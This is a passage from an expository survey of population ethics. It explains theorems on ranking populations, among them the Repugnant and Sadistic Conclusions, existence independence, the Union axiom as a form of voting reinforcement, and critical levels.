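Pivato also describes "excess egalitarianism", a defect of actualist rules whose weights have a finite sum. Suppose ten billion people live at 100 and fifty live at 99, and an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth. The population can use its resources either to raise the fifty to 100 or to found a lunar colony whose trillion descendants will live at 1,000,000. If the existing population is large enough relative to how quickly the weights shrink, these rules rank helping the fifty above founding the colony.

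They can also rank a vast utopia below an empty world because a tiny fraction of its people have lives slightly below zero. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and so on, fourteen people at −1 are enough to make a world's score negative, however many others live at 10,000.

Possibilist rules that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion have the opposite defect, which Pivato considers even worse. Suppose thirty people have welfare 100 and any number of others have welfare 0.1, and we count from the best off with the same weights. Raising the top person's welfare by 0.000001 adds 0.0000005 to the score, while raising everyone at 0.1 to 1 adds less than 0.000000001. Pivato concludes that one might read his two theorems as impossibility results because of these defects.

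### When most people are unaffected

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, examine how rules that violate existence independence behave when a choice leaves most people unaffected. The unaffected "background population" might include past humans and animals, and perhaps inhabitants of other planets. They prove that with a large enough background population, average utilitarianism gives the same strict rankings as critical-level utilitarianism with the critical level set at the background's average welfare.

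Suppose the background population has an average welfare of 0, and we can add either 100 people at 1 or ten people at 5. Without a background population, the ten people have the higher average. With 80 background people, the averages are 100/180 and 50/90, which are equal. With more than 80, adding the 100 people gives the higher average as well as the higher total. Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion when we compare whole worlds, but it implies something very similar when we compare additions to a large existing population.

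For rules that count from the worst off, the result depends on how the weights shrink. If they level off at a positive number, the rule converges with total utilitarianism, at least when nobody affected is worse off than the worst-off person in the background. But the sum of such weights is infinite, so the rule does not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the weights shrink geometrically, the rule gives ever more extreme priority to the worse off. For example, if the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and there are ten background people at 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000.

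Geometric weights also imply what Tarsney and Thomas call the Snobbish Conclusion. With eleven background people at welfare 100, adding one person at 99 does harm that no number of further people at 1,000 can outweigh. They find this "crazy", because the harm does not come from a lower average or from more inequality.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the background population. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that it is at least 10¹³, about a thousand times the present human population, counting only past mammals and giving them less weight for their shorter lives and fewer cortical neurons. They ask how much welfare ten billion people with welfare 1 should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives with welfare 2. They set the initial risk at one half and the background's average welfare at 0. For a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk,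 average utilitarianism would justify a loss per person of up to about 0.000000002 with no background, 0.000004 with a background of 10¹³, and 0.02 with one of 10²⁰. The last figure is almost the same as under critical-level utilitarianism.

An average utilitarian could reply that we should count only people in our own future, but this can set people with identical values against each other. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, an earlier agent creates either a person at welfare 0, who will have died before a later agent acts, or a person at −1, who will live in the later agent's time. The later agent then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the earlier agent creates the person at 0, the later agent ignores that person and creates the one at 6, so the average for the earlier agent is 3. If the earlier agent creates the person at −1, the later agent counts that person and creates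 the three at 5, so the average is 3.5. The earlier agent therefore creates the person at −1. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for the earlier agent and 5 for the later one.

### Avoiding both Conclusions

Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, looks for rules that avoid both Conclusions while favouring equality. One axiom requires that, for any population of lives worth living, some increase in these people's welfare would make up for adding one person at zero welfare. Sakamoto proves that no rule can satisfy this axiom, avoid both Conclusions, and meet weak conditions of equity, efficiency and continuity.

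If a rule avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, adding one person with welfare just above zero is at least as good as adding many just below zero, and adding many just above is at least as good as adding one just below. By continuity, adding one person at exactly zero is then as good as adding a billion at zero, so an increase in welfare that makes up for adding one also makes up for adding a billion. Under the equity condition, sharing out everyone's welfare equally cannot make things worse. With enough people at zero, the equal share is as close to zero as we like, which leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. The equal-sharing step fails for Pivato's possibilist rules that avoid both Conclusions, because they do not always favour equal shares.

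Sakamoto instead drops the axiom about adding a person at zero. The resulting rule adds a term that increases with total welfare up to a limit to the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which is zero if anyone is at or below zero. If the first term is T/(1+|T|), where T is total welfare, any number of people at 1 score less than 2, while one person at 10 scores about 10.9. This rule also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. For example, adding ten people at 0.1 to a pair at 6 gives 1.13, while adding one person at −1 gives 0.92.

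The drawback is that a single person at zero can drastically lower a population's score. Adding one person at zero lowers the pair's score from 6.92 to 0.92. Trillions of people with wonderful lives would score less than 1 if one other person lived at zero. Sakamoto concedes that this is implausible.

Sakamoto shows that a stronger ban on sadistic additions is equivalent to existence independence. The ban requires that if one group is better than another on its own, adding it to any existing population is better than adding the other, and likewise for "at least as good". If there is one population to which adding a person at some level c makes no difference, independence implies that adding a person at c never makes a difference. The equal-sharing argument then works with people at c instead of zero, so enough lives slightly above c are better than any given population. Sakamoto concludes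 that the acceptable rankings either satisfy independence and imply this weaker Repugnant Conclusion, as critical-level utilitarianism does, or violate independence, as Pivato's rank-additive rules do.

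## Counting people as votes are counted: a theorem of 2025

Existence independence almost implies that populations must be ranked by adding up a number for each person. In *Population Ethics*, Rusonik and Gilboa (2025) call it the Union axiom and prove that only two more axioms are needed to complete the implication.

They imagine a social planner who compares possible populations of the far future, made up entirely of people not yet conceived. Each person occupies a position, which might be an income, a state of health or a whole life history. A population profile I gives the number of people, I(p), in each position p. This is mathematically the same as a vote profile, with positions instead of kinds of vote. There may be infinitely many positions, but each population is finite, and combining two separate populations means adding their counts for each position.

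Writing I ≿ J for "I is at least as good as J", the three axioms are:

- Weak order: the planner can compare any two profiles, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Union: I ≿ J if and only if I+K ≿ J+K.
- Archimedean: if K is better than L, then for any I and J there is a number n such that I+nK is better than J+nL.

A ranking satisfies all three if and only if there is a number u(p) for each position p such that

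I ≿ J exactly when Σₚ I(p)u(p) ≥ Σₚ J(p)u(p).

The numbers are unique except that one can multiply them all by the same positive number. If three people in position p are as good as five in position q, and both groups are better than an empty population, then u(p) is 5/3 times u(q). If adding one person in position p makes a population better, u(p) is positive.

Like Myerson's, the proof uses a hyperplane. All the differences I−J where I is better than J lie on one side of it, and the Archimedean axiom ensures that none of them lies in the hyperplane itself.

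Rusonik and Gilboa acknowledge that their result falls under a more general theorem in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky. That theorem concerns any objects we can combine and compare, such as rods laid end to end. Nebel had already applied it to welfare in *Extensive measurement in social choice* (2024). The economist Kenneth Arrow once said he would like to be a utilitarian but did not know what the utilities were that he was supposed to add. Nebel answers that welfare can be added if lives combine as lengths do, but regards it as an open question whether they do.

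### What the Union axiom assumes

Rusonik and Gilboa illustrate Union with a policy that affects one place but not another, where a population K will live whatever the planner chooses.

One objection is that people may envy or pity each other, so that K's presence affects how well the others live. The planner can respond by making positions more detailed. Having an income of x while others have 2x would then be a different position from having x while everyone has x. But the axioms apply to every profile, even one in which two people each have half as much as the other. Rusonik and Gilboa suggest that such people might be misinformed, though they admit this takes some imagination.

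The choice of positions also affects what the theorem implies about length of life. If a position describes one period of life, such as a year, someone who lives for eighty years counts eighty times, and that life is exactly as good as two forty-year lives under the same conditions. If a position describes a whole life, the planner can value the long life differently from the two short ones.

Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, give an argument for existence independence that uses lotteries. Suppose a coin toss decides between two populations, U and V, and a further group W will exist only on one side of the coin. In the first lottery, heads produces U and W, and tails produces V. In the second, heads produces U alone, and tails produces V and W. Every possible person has the same chance of existing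 in both lotteries, and the same prospects if they do exist, so it seems that the lotteries should be equally good. If we evaluate lotteries by their expected value, then

value(U+W) + value(V) = value(U) + value(V+W).

U's advantage over V is therefore the same with or without W. An egalitarian or an average utilitarian can reject the first step, because they care who exists alongside whom, and this differs between the two lotteries.

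### Enough small gains

The Archimedean axiom implies the Repugnant Conclusion if some poor position has a positive u. Let K be one person in that position, and let L and I both be the empty population. K is better than L because u is positive. The axiom then implies that, for any population J of very good lives, some number of people in the poor position is better than J. For example, if u equals welfare, 10 billion people at welfare 10 have a total of 100 billion, and more than a trillion people at 0.1 have a higher total.

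A planner can satisfy all three axioms and avoid this by giving poor but worthwhile lives a u of zero or less, as critical-level utilitarianism does. But the Archimedean axiom has similar consequences when nobody is added. Rusonik and Gilboa consider one person who may live or die, and others whose monthly income may be $1,000 or $1,100. If the higher income is better, enough people receiving the extra $100 must outweigh the death. Rusonik and Gilboa do not offer their theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. They think adding utilities is reasonable in some settings but not others, and that the axiom helps to tell which, since it is less objectionable when no extreme outcomes are at stake.

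They mention that one might do without the axiom by using utilities that are not real numbers, but do not pursue this. A short derivation, which is not in their paper, shows that weak order and Union alone still lead to sums, with values in an ordered group:

1. For any profiles I and J, take the difference I−J, a list of whole numbers that may be negative. Call it "non-negative" if I ≿ J.
2. It does not matter which profiles produce the difference. If I−J = I′−J′, then I+J′ = I′+J. By Union, I ≿ J holds exactly when I+J′ ≿ J+J′, which is the same comparison as I′+J ≿ J′+J, and this holds exactly when I′ ≿ J′.
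3. Non-negative differences add up to non-negative differences. If I ≿ J and I′ ≿ J′, then I+I′ ≿ J+I′ ≿ J+J′.
4. Since the planner can compare any two profiles, every difference or its negative is non-negative. If we treat the differences between equally good profiles as zero, the differences form an ordered group.
5. Let u(p) be the difference between one person in position p and nobody. Then I ≿ J exactly when Σₚ I(p)u(p) ranks at least as high as Σₚ J(p)u(p).

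Conversely, any ranking by such sums satisfies weak order and Union. If the planner cannot compare all profiles, the same steps work, but some of the sums are also unranked.

These rankings include views on which no number of poor lives outweighs a good one. In an example from Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, each life has two numbers, one for higher goods such as autonomy and meaning, and one for lower goods such as sensual pleasure. Populations are ranked by their total higher goods, and lower goods only break ties. If a wonderful life is worth (10, 5) and a barely good one (0, 1), a trillion barely good lives are worth (0, 1 trillion), which still ranks below one wonderful life. Baker (2025) notes in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* that such views are popular partly because they can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

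Thornley explains a problem with these views. Suppose a series of slight reductions leads from a wonderful life to a barely good one. At some step, the first number must fall from positive to zero. One life just above that step is then better than any number of lives just below it, although the two kinds of life differ only slightly. Supporters of these views can avoid this only by leaving a great many populations unranked.

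Thornley argues that real-valued sums face the same problem. If the reductions continue until the life is bad, u must at some step fall from positive to zero or below. Any number of lives just before that step is better than any number just after it. Thornley concludes that the problem gives little reason to prefer Archimedean views. Defenders of those views might reply that a sharp boundary between lives that make the world better and lives that do not is easier to accept than one between two kinds of good life.

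### Sums from individual preferences

In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) also arrive at sums that need not be real numbers, but they start from individuals' rankings of options such as lotteries. These rankings may be incomplete and may treat some goods as infinitely more valuable than others. In one example, a person cannot rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, though two units of either are better than one of the other, and money matters only as a tie-breaker. Three numbers represent each option, and the rule for comparing them leaves some pairs of options unranked.

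They prove that if society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, its ranking comes from a linear transformation of the individual values. If stronger conditions of this kind also hold and the population is finite, society's ranking comes from a sum of values that represent the individuals' rankings. This sum comes from respecting individual preferences rather than from merging populations.

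That theorem concerns a fixed set of people. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas 2020) extends a related approach to populations of different sizes. It assumes a single ranking of the prospects a person might face, which may include non-existence. If this ranking satisfies strong independence, the central axiom of expected utility theory, society must rank lotteries by expected total utility, where utility may again consist of several numbers. Given the paper's other axioms, strong independence is essentially equivalent to a strong form of separability between people. As in the coin-toss argument for existence independence, a principle about risk leads to a principle about people whom a choice does not affect.

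### Union as a kind of reinforcement

Reinforcement applies only when two electorates choosing from the same list of alternatives share a winner, whereas in Union the alternatives are themselves two populations, and we add the same people to both. Rusonik and Gilboa do not cite the voting theorems, and Nebel mentions Pivato's 2013 paper only in a footnote about the algebra. However, a simple construction connects the two axioms.

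Comparing two populations can be treated as an election between two worlds. For each position p, one kind of ballot stands for a person in that position in the first world, and another kind stands for a person in that position in the second. Each vote profile describes a pair of populations, I in the first world and J in the second. The first world wins if I is better, the second wins if J is better, and they tie if the populations are equally good.

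If I ≿ J and I′ ≿ J′, reinforcement requires I+I′ ≿ J+J′, with a strict result if either separate result is strict. Union implies this by the third step of the derivation above. Conversely, reinforcement implies Union if we assume that every population ties with itself. When we merge the election between I and J with a tie between K and K, reinforcement requires the result between I+K and J+K to be the same as between I and J, which is what Union says. Transitivity follows too. If I ≿ J and J ≿ L, merging the two elections gives I+J ≿ J+L, and Union lets us remove J from both sides.

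The Archimedean axiom becomes the overwhelming majority condition, since enough copies of a victory for K over L must outweigh any fixed result between I and J. The election is also neutral, since swapping the two worlds along with their ballots reverses the result. With finitely many positions, it is therefore a scoring rule with real-valued scores, by Myerson's theorem. Without the Archimedean axiom, it is still a scoring rule by Pivato's theorem, with scores in an ordered group.

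But the case for reinforcement in ordinary elections does not carry over so easily. Nobody casts the ballots in this election, so the strategic argument that voters should know whom they are helping does not apply. The ballots also describe people who will live in one world or the other, rather than two districts' opinions on a shared question. Someone who cares about equality or average welfare could therefore accept reinforcement for elections but reject Union.

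### The level at which a life counts as neutral

Adding the same constant to all the scores on one ballot never changes the winner of an election, because the same people vote whichever alternative wins. But if we add 100 to u(p) for every position, each population gains 100 points per person, which favours larger populations. The added constant makes no difference between populations of the same size, which total, average and critical-level utilitarianism all rank in the same way.

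Theorems about ordinary elections therefore cannot determine the welfare level at which a new life counts as neutral, but a ranking of populations of different sizes must. In the election between two worlds, each ballot compares a person's life in one world with their absence from the other. Adding a constant to both sides of that comparison doesn't change the gap between them, u(p), whose sign determines whether adding the person is good or bad.

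Rusonik and Gilboa derive the zero from the planner's ranking, as the point where the planner is indifferent between a person's existing and not existing. But their axioms do not determine which lives are neutral. If w(p) is the welfare of a person in position p, both u(p) = w(p) and u(p) = w(p)−4 satisfy them. Thornley distinguishes whether a life is good for the person who lives it from whether adding it makes a population better. Critical-level utilitarians give different answers to these two questions for lives with welfare just above zero.

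Nebel's axioms, by contrast, imply that the neutral level is zero welfare. We can think of Nebel's alternatives as histories that may follow one another, so that the same person may live in several of them and accumulate welfare. A life is neutral if living it twice is as good for the person as living it once, which is true only if its welfare is zero. If everyone in a history z has such a life, then z followed by z is as good as z alone. We can add an earlier history x to both sides, so x followed by two copies of z is as good as x followed by one. We can then remove one copy of z from each side, so x followed by z is as good as x alone, and the neutral lives make no difference.

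A critical level of 4 violates these axioms. Suppose Ann gets 3 units of welfare in one history and Ben gets 3 in another. An impartial planner ranks the two histories equally. If we add the same earlier history, in which Ann gets 3, to both, the axioms require the results to be equally good. Ann now has 6 units in the first case, and Ann and Ben have 3 each in the second. Both totals are 6, but under the critical level, the first case is worth 2 and the second −2. A critical-level utilitarian would reply that it matters whether welfare goes to an existing person or a new one, and so would reject Nebel's requirement that social value add up across histories in the same way as individual welfare.

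### When the choice decides who can vote

Suppose policy A would produce 100 people with welfare 6, and policy B would produce 150 different people with welfare 5. Each group would vote unanimously for the policy that leads to its existence. There is no single electorate whose ballots we could count before making the choice, and whichever policy we choose, everyone who then exists will approve of it. We could merge the two possible electorates, and B would win by 150 to 100. But giving every ballot the same weight amounts to preferring whichever population is larger, even if its members are miserable. Once we weight the ballots, the result depends on where we put the neutral level:

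| Ranking | A: 100 people at 6 | B: 150 people at 5 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 600 | 750 | B |
| Average welfare | 6 | 5 | A |
| Critical level 4 | 200 | 150 | A |
| Critical level 2 | 400 | 450 | B |

With a critical level of 3, the policies tie at 300 each. Total welfare and both critical levels satisfy all of Rusonik and Gilboa's axioms, so the axioms do not determine which policy is better. Average welfare violates Union because it ranks A above B, but ranks B above A once another 200 people with welfare 0 are added to both outcomes.

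There may also be no exact neutral level. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley discusses views on which adding a life within a certain range of welfare makes a population neither better nor worse, but does not leave it exactly as good either. One version ranks a population above another only if it is better at every critical level in the range. If the range runs from 2 to 4, neither A nor B is better, and they are not equally good.

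Lederman and colleagues argue against such gaps. Suppose that in one lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ann exists alone or with both Ben and Cara. In a second lottery, a coin toss decides whether Ann exists with Ben or with Cara. Everyone who exists has the same welfare. In both lotteries, Ann is certain to exist and Ben and Cara each have a one-half chance of existing, so the lotteries should be equally good. If we slightly raise Ann's welfare in both outcomes of the first lottery, it becomes better than the second. But it seems that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as one of the other's. A population of one or three people must therefore be comparable with a population of two. Lederman and colleagues prove that these principles, combined with their axioms about expected value, leave only rankings with a single critical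 level. Anyone who thinks that A and B are incomparable must reject at least one of those assumptions.
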